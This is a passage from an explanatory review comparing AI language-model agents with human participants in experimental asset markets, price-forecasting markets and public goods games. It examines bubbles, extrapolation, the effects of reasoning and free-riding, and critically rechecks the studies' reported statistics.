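Human prices averaged 31, and half of them were between 19 and 40. One reached 102. The figure of 429.80 actually understates how far individual human markets strayed, because Henning and colleagues calculated it from the average price path. If one market peaks early and another late, averaging flattens both peaks. We can estimate the error without this smoothing from the mean and standard deviation of all the human prices:

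(31.31 − 14)² + 16.42² ≈ 569

GPT-3.5's figures fail the same check. Henning and colleagues report that its prices had a mean of 16.48, a standard deviation of 0.92 and a maximum of 20. That implies a mean squared error of about 7, not the reported 26, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same prices. GPT-3.5's place at the bottom of the ranking is therefore uncertain, but the gap between people and all six models is far too large for this discrepancy to affect that comparison.

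Low stakes and poor understanding might explain some of the human traders' mispricing. Participants had to answer only one of five comprehension questions correctly to take part, and 200 units of laboratory cash were worth one dollar, so paying 42 for a share worth 14 wasted only 14 cents before interest. These factors are unlikely to explain most of the mispricing, since Luengo and colleagues found very large errors in a similar market after a quiz meant to ensure that everyone understood the basic features.

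In two of the three mixed-model markets that Henning and colleagues ran, prices stayed near 14. In the third, a clear bubble formed, with a lower peak than in the human markets and a burst of trading near the end. The models' average final wealth across the three markets ranged only from 669 to 690. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such a mixture produces a bubble, but they show that one can form even if several members of the group price the share well on their own.

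### Fourteen models and a wide spread

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used almost the same market and concluded that AI agents reproduce human trading biases and bubbles. They tested fourteen models over 20 periods. Some markets had twenty copies of one model, and others had twelve copies each of two models. The average price across all models rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell, a hump shape familiar from human markets.

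The average hides very large differences. The last column of the table shows the error in the markets that each model shared with another.

| Model | Mean squared error, alone | Typical distance from 14, alone | Mean squared error, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 | 8.29 |
| Cogito V2 Preview | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.70 |
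| Qwen3 235B | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| Grok 3 | 3.09 | 1.8 | 5.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.62 | 2.9 | 15.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.46 | 4.3 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.33 | 5.2 | 29.92 |
| GPT-4o | 27.60 | 5.3 | 21.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.69 | 7.0 | 33.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 105.99 | 10.3 | 53.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.83 | 10.7 | 99.81 |

Six of the fourteen models priced the share almost perfectly, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 account for about 62 percent of the total error in the single-model markets. An average over all fourteen therefore depends heavily on these two, and leaving them out would make AI traders' pricing look much more accurate.

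Some of the best scores may come from markets in which hardly anyone traded. If no bid reaches any ask, the program reports the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask as the price. If the asset is worth 14 and all twenty agents bid 13 and ask 15, the program reports a perfect price without a single trade. In the DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 markets, the variance in wealth between agents was zero to the last decimal reported. Agents start with identical portfolios, but once some hold more shares than others, random dividends should make their wealth diverge. These agents therefore almost certainly traded very little. Trading little is reasonable when everyone agrees on the value, but it means these markets barely tested how the agents set prices together.

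Mixing models helped in some cases. The squared error in GPT-4o mini's markets was half as large when it traded with another model, but errors were larger when DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 did so. Ouyang and Sui conclude that rational agents can dampen a bubble but that speculative agents can also draw rational ones into overvaluing the asset, so a market's stability depends on which models are in it and in what proportions.

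### Why the headlines differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different benchmarks. Ouyang and Sui had no human markets of their own and compared prices with the fundamental value of 14, while Henning and colleagues compared AI markets with human ones. The worst model in Ouyang and Sui's study had a mean squared error of 114, about a quarter of the 430 for people in Henning and colleagues' study. By that standard, all fourteen models mispriced the asset less than human traders did, even though several clearly produced bubbles.

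Whether a market counts as a bubble also depends on the definition. When Ouyang and Sui compare bubble periods with other periods, they count any price above 14 as a bubble. At least three-quarters of the GPT-4o prices in the study by Henning and colleagues were 15 or higher, so under Ouyang and Sui's later definition that market was in a bubble most of the time. Henning and colleagues classed it as rational because its price was never far from 14.

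Differences in models and definitions can't fully explain the gap between the two studies' results. Two models appear in both studies, and their mean squared errors were about 35 times as high in the second. GPT-4o's was 0.79 in the first study and 27.60 in the second, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.54 and 18.46. Judging by the models' price statistics, averaging the price paths before measuring the error might account for a factor of two or three, which leaves a large difference unexplained.

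The prompts' wording should have pushed the results in the opposite direction. Ouyang and Sui told each agent that it was a "rational, profit-maximizing participant" and that the share's value was exactly 14 at all times. Henning and colleagues gave the dividends, interest and buyback price but did not state the value in every period. They also warned agents that other traders might not make optimal decisions, which gives an agent a reason to speculate.

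Other details may have mattered more. Henning and colleagues kept each order within a range around the last price (20 percent either way in the human version), while Ouyang and Sui's published prompt has no such limit. Their prompt also lists only the last three periods of market history, which might draw attention to recent price changes. No one has yet tested these differences one at a time, with the same model under both sets of instructions, so for now we can attribute a mispricing score only to a model in a particular setup.

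Some newer models did better than their predecessors, but not all did. The error fell from 114 with Meta's Llama 3.1 to almost zero with Llama 3.3, and from 50 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.25 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a larger error than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Henning and colleagues tested only models released by the end of 2024, and the newest models in the later study date from mid-2025, so neither study covers current models.

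### Do the agents share human biases?

Ouyang and Sui also looked for biases behind the prices. One is the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. An agent with a gain was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller. The difference fell to 2 to 3 points after they accounted for the agents' price expectations.

That effect is small, and part of it may reflect good judgment rather than bias. Ouyang and Sui treated the agents' four starting shares as if they had cost 14 each. For an agent that hasn't bought any more, a "gain" just means that the price is above 14, which is when a rational trader should sell. Accounting for price forecasts doesn't fully solve this, because an agent can expect a high price to last and still know that the share is worth less. A better test would compare agents that face the same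 price but paid different amounts for their shares.

The evidence for extrapolation, the habit of expecting recent price changes to continue, is stronger. After a 10 percent rise in the price, agents expected the return over the next ten periods to be about 4 to 6 percentage points higher, even though a price above the constant value of 14 should eventually fall back. The forecasts Henning and colleagues collected point in a similar direction. GPT-4o's agents kept the market price near 14, at an average of 14.94, but their forecasts for ten rounds ahead averaged 17.06.

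Agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors tend to, buying when they expected a rise. Ouyang and Sui attribute this partly to the way language models work. An agent writes its forecast and then its orders in the same reply, so the forecast becomes part of the text that shapes the orders. Asking for forecasts and orders in separate requests would show how much of this consistency depends on writing them together.

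An excess of bids over asks predicted a price rise in the next period, as it had among human traders in 1988. This supports the claim that prices in these markets adjust gradually, but it is weak evidence that the AI traders think like people, because simple programs can also produce bubbles.

Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score the agents' written plans and insights for twenty mechanisms that economists have linked to bubbles. When the price was above 14, the notes scored about 0.2 higher on a 0-to-1 scale for buying to resell at a higher price, and about 0.18 higher for following price trends. Ouyang and Sui conclude that agents often recognize a bubble and join it knowingly. This would fit the speculative explanation of human bubbles, especially as the prompt had told every agent the correct value. However, the scoring model was also given the current price relative to fundamental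 value. This information revealed whether there was a bubble, which may have influenced the scores. Hiding the price from the scoring model would be an easy improvement.

### Prompts that enlarge or shrink a bubble

In their last experiment, Ouyang and Sui added an instruction to every agent's prompt that either encouraged or discouraged one of the twenty mechanisms. The reported results are almost certainly average prices. Ouyang and Sui describe them as changes in the scores for reasoning, but those scores only run from 0 to 1, and the reported figures are between 14 and 23. Without an added instruction, the average was 16.96, about 21 percent above fundamental value.

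Encouraging agents to follow trends raised the average to 22.28, and telling them to think in terms of a new era, in which old rules no longer apply, raised it to 22.53. Encouraging them to buy for resale had a similar effect. Discouraging extrapolation lowered the average to 14.73. Most of the other instructions that encouraged a mechanism, including those for overconfidence and herding, made no clear difference.

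These results show that a few sentences in a prompt can move the price of a whole market. They are weaker evidence that the agents were biased without those prompts, because an agent that follows trends when told to is following instructions. Some of the prompts that discouraged the bias also directed agents back to the constant fundamental value, which nearly gives them the answer.

An accurate price is poor evidence that the agents reasoned well. When Ouyang and Sui encouraged loss aversion, a bias that makes people weigh losses more heavily than gains, the average price fell to 14.09, closer to fundamental value than under any of the instructions meant to make the agents more rational. Loss-averse agents were presumably less willing to pay high prices, and in this market their caution happened to move the price toward that value.

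Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require companies to include such guardrails in the prompts of AI trading agents. In their experiment, every agent received the same instruction, but a real market would include traders without it. Their mixed-model markets give some reason to doubt that the guardrails would work as well there, because when Llama 3.1 shared a market with another model, the mean squared error was still 100, compared with 114 when it traded alone.

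## What happens when AI agents' forecasts set the price?

When agents trade shares, an agent's forecast affects the price only if it leads the agent to place an order. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, a formula turns participants' predictions directly into the price, which lets economists study expectations separately from trading. In these experiments, some AI models kept the price exactly at fundamental value for fifty periods, others produced larger bubbles than people did, and one mixture of six models formed a bubble in about half of its runs.

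### How a shared mistake comes true

In the 2008 experiment by Cars Hommes and colleagues, six participants each advise a pension fund for 50 periods. The fund can leave its money in the bank at 5 percent interest per period, or buy a share that pays an average dividend of 3 guilders per period. An adviser who forecasts a higher price makes the fund want more shares, and because the supply of shares never changes, the price goes up. A computer calculates it as

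*p*ₜ = (*F*ₜ₊₁ + 3) / 1.05

where *F*ₜ₊₁ is the average of the six forecasts for the next period. The share costs what the funds expect to have from it one period later, its price plus a dividend, less one period's interest.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 / 1.05, which is 60. This is the fundamental value, and participants can find it by dividing the dividend by the interest rate (3 / 0.05). They know both numbers, but the instructions don't mention 60, and participants don't know the price formula or how many others are in the market. In the call markets, the prompts did contain the correct price of 14.

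If all six forecast 100, the price is 103 / 1.05, or about 98. The forecasts are 40 above the share's value but less than 2 above its price. When everyone makes the same forecast *F*, the error is always (*F* − 60) / 21, so the price is only about a twentieth of the way from the shared forecast to the share's value.

The payment rule rewards participants only for predicting the price, whatever the value is. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and the reward shrinks with the square of the error until it reaches zero at an error of 7. If all six participants keep forecasting 100, each earns about 1,204 points per period. If one of them switches to the correct value of 60, the price falls to about 92. All six then earn nothing, because the one who switched is far too low and the other five are more than 7 too high.

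A group that agrees on a constant price above 207 earns nothing, because every forecast is off by more than 7. But if the gap between the price and 60 grows by exactly 5 percent per period, and everyone expects that, all the forecasts are exactly right. Economists call this a rational bubble, and it shows that accurate forecasts don't prove that a market prices the share correctly.

People did much worse than that. *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (Bao, Hennequin and colleagues, 2019) describes the results of the 2008 experiment and compares them with those of its own larger experiment. Large bubbles formed in five of the six original markets, with prices up to about fifteen times the fundamental value. Prices rose slowly for fifteen to twenty periods, then quickly, and peaked between periods 22 and 38. The undisclosed limit of 1,000 on forecasts kept the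 price from exceeding 1,003 / 1.05, or about 955. Once participants reached the limit, the trend reversed and the market crashed. Most markets then produced another bubble, and none settled at the fundamental value of 60.

Bao and colleagues tested whether a few irrational participants had caused these bubbles. If so, their influence should shrink in larger groups. They ran seven markets with 21 to 32 people each. Six had large bubbles, and in most of them the first peak came between periods 13 and 16, earlier than in the small groups. Participants never saw one another's forecasts, so they could only have coordinated through the price. The instructions gave 0 to 100 as the likely range for the first prices, and many people started with a forecast of about 50. Forecasts of 50 produce a price of 50.5, so people raised their next forecasts and saw the price rise again.

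A bubble in a forecasting market makes the whole group poorer, whereas a bubble among share traders only moves money between them. Bao and colleagues found that no participant in the six unstable markets earned more than €3.60 from forecasting, out of a possible €25.

### When high forecasts lower the price

Higher forecasts raise the price in this market, which economists call positive feedback. Many markets for goods have negative feedback instead. If farmers expect a high price for corn, they plant more, and the larger harvest pushes the price down.

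Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, built two markets that differed only in whether the feedback was positive or negative. Both used the same numbers as the pension-fund market, with a small random disturbance, but participants forecast only one period ahead. In the negative-feedback version, the price is (123 − *F*) / 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is again 60, but if everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 22, so participants learn at once that they were badly wrong.

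Heemeijer and colleagues ran thirteen markets with six people each. In the six markets with negative feedback, the price fluctuated at first and then settled near 60, mostly before the tenth period. In the seven with positive feedback, it tended to swing slowly around 60 and rarely settled there. People agreed sooner when feedback was positive, often after a single period, but on the wrong price, so agreement within a group is a poor sign that the group is right.

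del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated both markets with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they queried in March and April 2024. With negative feedback, GPT-4's prices settled in 10 to 15 periods, nearly as fast as people's, while GPT-3.5's took about 25. With positive feedback, GPT-4's prices quickly stabilized slightly above 60, as they had in one of the human markets. GPT-3.5's rose and fell in long swings and did not converge.

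To compare strategies, the study estimated how much of the latest price change each participant added to its forecast. With positive feedback, people added 0.67 of the change on average. GPT-4 agents added close to that share, and GPT-3.5 agents added more. With negative feedback, people and both models added roughly none of it. However, the agents' instructions described which kind of market they were in, so they did not have to discover it. The agents' strategies also varied less than people's.

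The results for GPT-4 depended on how much of its earlier reasoning an agent could reread. Every agent saw all past prices and its own past forecasts. Prices converged when agents could also reread their reasoning from the last three or five periods, but did not settle in either market when they could reread only the last period's.

In one GPT-3.5 bubble, a small change in one agent's forecast was enough to reverse the trend. The price had been rising for many periods when the agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, which stopped the rise. The other agents then began to lower their forecasts, and the price fell until the end of the experiment. The first agent's written explanation had still predicted a further increase, a discrepancy that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute to randomness in the model's output.

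### Fifteen models in the 2008 market

The study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested that AI agents behave like a somewhat uniform group of people. Saxena and colleagues then tested fifteen models in the 2008 design, in which people had produced the enormous bubbles. They ran 188 markets, each with six agents using the same model, and found much larger differences between models.

They measured overpricing as the average gap between the price and the fundamental value of 60, and also recorded the peak price. They counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. Lower and higher thresholds gave nearly the same classification.

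Their test of bias asks whether an agent's errors are systematic. Across all periods, they fitted the line

*p* = *a* + *b* × forecast

to each agent's forecasts and the actual prices. If the forecasts are right on average, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. An agent counts as biased if the data rule this out.

The table converts the study's averages into prices. The human figures come from the six markets of 2008.

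| Traders | Markets | Average price | Average peak price | Markets with a bubble | Biased agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 430 | 913 | 100% | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 425 | 954 | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 255 | 919 | 100% | 75% |
| **People** | 6 | 204 | 790 | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 187 | 428 | 40% | 40% |
| o3 | 6 | 145 | 810 | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 76 | 95 | 0% | 100% |
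| OLMO-Instruct | 20 | 68 | 77 | 0% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 65 | 78 | 0% | 98% |
| R1-Qwen | 17 | 65 | 73 | 0% | 79% |
| R1-Llama | 19 | 61 | 67 | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 60 | 66 | 0% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 58 | 61 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 61 | 61 | 0% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 60 | 60 | 0% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 60 | 60 | 0% | 0% |

Five models formed bubbles: o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and o3. OLMO-Think's price peaked at 954 on average, close to the highest the formula allows. Three models, GPT-5 mini and the two Gemini models, held the price at or very near 60. The other seven formed no bubbles but made systematic errors. GPT-4o mini, for instance, overpriced the share by about a quarter on average.

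The bias test checks whether an agent's errors follow a pattern, not how large they are. Prices in GPT-4.1's markets averaged 60 and peaked at about 66, yet 81 percent of its agents were biased because their small errors followed a pattern. Only 22 percent of o3's agents were biased, although every o3 market had a bubble. Anyone using this design to compare models therefore needs to measure both bias and the size of the errors.

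Three of the models overpriced the share more than people had on average, which no model had done in the call markets. The models also ranked differently in the two designs. GPT-4o mini was among the least accurate in the call markets of Ouyang and Sui, but its errors here were far smaller relative to the share's value and never grew into a bubble.

Saxena and colleagues consider Qwen3-14B the closest match to people. Its average price of 255 is within the range of the six human markets, about 116 to 306, while o3-mini's average of 430 is far above it. The next table compares how prices moved.

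| | People | o3-mini | Qwen3-14B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range covered by the middle half of prices | 214 | 458 | 279 | 0 |
| Periods from start of bubble to peak | 15.6 | 7.5 | 6.6 | no bubble |
| Periods after the peak until the price halved | 3.2 | 13.7 | 8.6 | no bubble |
| Bubbles that grew faster than a rational bubble | 80% | 100% | 95% | no bubble |

Qwen3-14B matches people well in overall overpricing and volatility, but its bubbles grew more than twice as fast as people's and took almost three times as long to lose half their height. A researcher using it to study how bubbles end would get the wrong answer. Saxena and colleagues claim only that the model resembles people better than rational expectations theory does. That theory assumes participants know how the market works and forecast accordingly. It allows either a constant price of 60 or a rational bubble,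 and neither resembles the repeated booms and crashes of the human markets.

The number of runs varies by model, with only six for each OpenAI and Gemini model. Six identical outcomes make it likely that a result is typical of the model, but they don't rule out occasional exceptions. Saxena and colleagues didn't test any Claude models.

### Why some models form bubbles

Participants have to forecast the next period's price before they see the current one, so the latest price they know is from the previous period. A common strategy is to start from that price and add a multiple of its last change. Bao and colleagues simulated this rule and found that prices converge if the multiple is small and swing ever further from 60 if it is well above 1.

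Suppose the price has just risen from 60 to 70. If all six agents add 0.4 times that change to the latest price, they forecast 74, and the next price is about 73, so the rise slows from 10 to about 3. If they instead add 1.3 times the change, they forecast 83, and the price rises by about 12 to 82, which leads to even higher forecasts in the next period. How strongly agents extrapolate can thus determine whether prices in the same market settle or explode.

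Saxena and colleagues tested how strongly each model extrapolates by showing it the same six-period price history, which rose from about 54 to 67, and asking for a forecast of period 8. They also measured capability with an index of three benchmarks that emphasize mathematics and scientific reasoning. Models with low capability that extrapolated cautiously formed no bubbles, but they didn't find the fundamental value either. The most capable models generally forecast 60, however strongly they extrapolated in the separate test. Bubbles came from models in between, which could project an accelerating trend and would forecast very high prices.

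The agents' written explanations fit this account. In markets with bubbles, they seldom mentioned a fundamental value and often used curved projections, such as constant percentage growth. GPT-4.1 also often used such projections, but it toned down its forecasts while the price was rising, and no bubble formed.

The price depends on how high the forecasts are, whatever method produces them, so straight-line projections can make it jump too, not only curved ones, if agents extend the line for the full two periods. After a rise from 60 to 70, an agent doing this would forecast 90, and if every agent did so, the price would jump to about 89.

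The capability account is plausible, but Saxena and colleagues developed it from the same fifteen models it explains. The evidence for it would be stronger if it also correctly predicted how other models behave. Several of the stronger models also recognized the experiment from its instructions, so prior knowledge as well as skill may have helped some of them find 60.

An experiment with a single model, Qwen3-14B, gives firmer evidence. The reasoning that this model normally writes before answering can be turned off. All 20 markets formed bubbles with reasoning on, and none of 40 did with it off. Nothing else changed, so reasoning caused the bubbles for this model. With reasoning off, 90 percent of the agents were still biased, but they didn't project the trend far enough to produce a bubble.

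Saxena and colleagues then kept reasoning off but told the agents to look for accelerating trends, for example by fitting a curve or an exponential model. Bubbles appeared in 52 percent of 40 markets. This supports the idea that strong extrapolation is the immediate cause of the bubbles, although the prompt may have affected the agents in other ways.

Reasoning doesn't always make AI markets unstable, since GPT-5 mini is also a reasoning model and its market stayed near 60. Qwen3-14B used its extra reasoning to continue the trend, although a single division would have given the fundamental value.

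### One mixture, two outcomes

In single-model markets, every model except Qwen3-32B formed a bubble in either all of its runs or none. Saxena and colleagues then put one agent from each of six models in the same market. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles on their own, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini had stayed at or near 60, and R1-Llama and Gemma had done neither.

Of 50 runs of this market under the same conditions, 26 produced a bubble. In 15 of those, the large price swings came in the first half of the run, in six they came in the second half after a calmer first half, and in five they lasted throughout. Of the 24 runs without a bubble, 15 were calm and nine had smaller but noticeable swings.

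Randomness in the models' answers determined how each run turned out, but reducing it didn't make the market predictable. Even at a temperature of 0.3, a setting that makes a model's answers less varied, bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs.

Two bubble-prone agents can't easily push the price past 300 by themselves, because that requires an average forecast above 312. If the other four agents had stayed at 60, the two would have had to forecast more than 800 on average. And if only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini had stayed at 60, the price could never have gone much above 650, well below the peaks that Saxena and colleagues observed. So at least some of the agents that forecast 60 in markets made up of a single model must have moved away from it in mixed markets.

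Saxena and colleagues placed one agent running on Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 mini among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models first forecast 60, then switched to following the trend. Switching was sensible because the experiment paid agents according to their forecast error. If the other five forecast 500, an agent that keeps forecasting 60 lowers the price from about 479 to 409, but its forecast is still off by about 350, so it earns nothing.

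GPT-5 mini first blended the fundamental value with the trend and only later relied on the trend alone. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to reason about how the others were forming their forecasts, and it based its own forecast on what it expected them to do. It sometimes cited the price formula, which its prompt did not contain, so part of its advantage may have come from knowing the experiment.

| Sixth agent | Its points per period | Points per Qwen3-14B agent | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods after the peak until the price halved |
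|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | | | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Flash increased volatility and GPT-5 mini reduced it, based on how quickly bubbles grew and collapsed. With Gemini 3 Flash in the market, bubbles rose slightly faster than in markets with only Qwen3-14B agents and collapsed much faster. With GPT-5 mini, they took longer to build up. But bubbles formed in every one of these runs, so GPT-5 mini slowed them without preventing them. The faster collapse with Gemini 3 Flash is a sign of instability, but it also brings an overpriced share back down sooner.

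The agent that made prices more volatile earned more than its neighbors, while the one that made them less volatile earned less than its neighbors. If companies chose trading agents by their earnings in a market like this one, they would favor the destabilizing model. Both mixtures did badly as groups, averaging about 400 points per agent, when six agents that keep forecasting 60 would earn the full 1,300 each.

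The unpredictable result comes from a single mixture of six models. Markets with five Qwen3-14B agents always produced a bubble, so mixing models doesn't always make a market unpredictable. Saxena and colleagues don't identify the mixture at which markets shift from always forming a bubble to being unpredictable. A simple way to look for it would be to replace the Qwen3-14B agents one at a time with a model that stays at 60.

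### Forecasts without trades

In a forecasting market, each agent advises a pension fund that trades automatically on the agent's forecast. The agent buys no shares itself, so it can't decide that a price is too high to pay, run out of cash, or lose money in a crash. Its lowest possible score in any period is zero points.

People seem to produce bubbles more easily when they make trading decisions than when they only forecast prices. In *Bubble Formation and (In)efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments*, Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz compared participants who only forecast prices, participants who only chose how much to buy or sell, and participants who did both. Prices strayed from fundamental value in all three groups, but further when participants made trading decisions. Some of the largest bubbles reached three times the fundamental value.

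The same may not hold for AI agents. In the call markets of Henning and colleagues, GPT-4o agents forecast that the price would rise well above 14 but kept trading close to 14. A formula that set prices directly from those forecasts would have overpriced the market more than the agents' own orders did. Researchers could test how much leaving out trading matters by giving the same models the three tasks that Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz gave to people.

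## Do AI agents contribute to public goods?

In a double auction, traders who pursue their own profit usually bring the group's total gain close to its maximum. In a public goods game, a player's own interest conflicts with the group's, because each player earns more by keeping money, while the group earns most if everyone gives it to a common fund. People typically start by giving about half of what they have and then give less each round. AI agents rarely follow this pattern. Many models keep giving at a steady or rising rate, while some reasoning models give almost nothing. When players can punish those who don't contribute, human groups give much more, but AI agents have mostly given less or the same amount.

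### One token in, 0.4 tokens back

Each of *N* players receives *e* tokens and decides how many of them, *c*, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α, which is greater than 1 but smaller than *N*, and divides the result equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. Player *i* ends the round with

πᵢ = *e* − *c*ᵢ + α(*c*₁ + … + *c*_N) / *N*

Suppose there are four players with 20 tokens each, and the multiplier is 1.6.

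| Contributions | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 32 | | 128 |
| Three give 20, one gives nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Nobody gives anything | | 20 | 80 |

A token in the pot grows to 1.6 tokens, but only 0.4 of a token comes back to the player who gave it. The player loses 0.6 tokens for each token given, whatever the others do, so a player who wants as many tokens as possible from a single round should give nothing. Economists call this free-riding. If all four players free-ride, each ends with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have if everyone gave everything.

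Playing a known number of rounds doesn't change the prediction. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so a self-interested player gives nothing. Everyone can foresee this, so self-interested players also give nothing in the round before it, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

If nobody knows when the game will end, contributing can earn a player more than free-riding. Suppose there is always an 80 percent chance of another round, and every player gives all 20 tokens each round until someone gives less, after which they all give nothing. The game lasts five rounds on average, so a player who keeps contributing can expect 32 tokens a round, or 160 in total. A player who free-rides from the start gets 44 tokens in the first round and can expect 20 in each of four more, or 124 in total.

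The standard benchmarks therefore disagree in this game. When players know when the game will end, a group that contributes nothing matches the theoretical prediction exactly but earns none of the 48 extra tokens available in each round. Human behavior resembles neither zero nor full contribution.

### How people play

People contribute an average of 37.7 percent of their endowment, according to a meta-analysis that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses as a benchmark. Contributions also fall as the game is repeated. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compares AI agents with 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, who took part in an experiment by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter. They played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each person received 20 tokens per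 round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every group member. Contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round.

Much of the decline comes from conditional cooperation, people's tendency to give more when others give more. To measure it, Urs Fischbacher, Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked participants what they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Conditional cooperators typically add 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token from the others. If most people give a little less than they see others give, the average gradually falls, even though few of them intend to free-ride. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) simulated players who follow such a rule, and their contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent of the endowment over ten rounds.

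Fehr and Gächter found that people contribute far more when they can punish each other. After seeing what everyone gave, a player can pay one token to take three tokens from another player. Many people do this even though they pay for it themselves and the whole group benefits if the free-rider starts contributing. In the figures Teo cites from Fehr and Gächter and from Herrmann and colleagues, people gave 3.0 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it. Herrmann and colleagues also found that in some societies people punished high contributors, which weakens the incentive to give.

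### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

The best-known claim about AI agents in this game is that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less well. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, using a design that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had used on people. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions, then contributed to that group's pot.

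Agents had another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments, and kept what they didn't spend. A reward cost the sender one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost the sender one and took three from the recipient. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed or punished.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff |
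|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

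The four conventional models at the top all gave more on average than any of the reasoning models below them. Llama 3.3 came close to the human figures from the original experiment, in which contributions averaged 18.3 tokens and 93 percent of participants ended up in the group with sanctions. But people punished about 1.7 times as often as they rewarded, while every AI model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o agents essentially never punished.

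Only some of the reasoning models free-ride. More than half of the contributions from o1-mini and o1-preview were 5 tokens or fewer, but o3-mini at medium effort never gave so little. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed close to a fixed, middling amount whatever happened. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, contrary to the headline claim, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the o1-preview figure.

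Scoring this game by contributions alone would rank these groups in the wrong order, because contributions don't show how many tokens are lost to punishment. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment removes four tokens from the group. Without punishment, an average contribution of *c* would give an average payoff of 40 + 0.6*c*. GPT-4o's payoff of 48.1 almost exactly matches this formula. Llama 3.3 should have earned 51.2 but earned 46.8, so GPT-4o's groups earned more despite contributing five tokens less. At high effort, o3-mini contributed more than 12 tokens per round and still earned less than the 40 tokens agents would have earned by doing nothing.

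In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested reasoning in a simpler setting. An agent in a group of four chose once between giving its whole endowment and giving nothing, and the experimenter doubled the contributions. The table shows how often the agent gave in 100 trials.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
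| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on) | 99 | 93 |

In all four pairs, the model gave less when it was the one using reasoning, by between 6 and 98 points. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The difference was smallest for Claude, where the comparison was between two settings of the same model.

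Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the decision in steps, which keeps the model constant. Giving fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with 15 steps. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one published sequence ends with an instruction to "ensure self-interest". An agent that follows such a list is partly obeying an instruction to be selfish, so the experiment shows that this kind of reasoning reduces giving, a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

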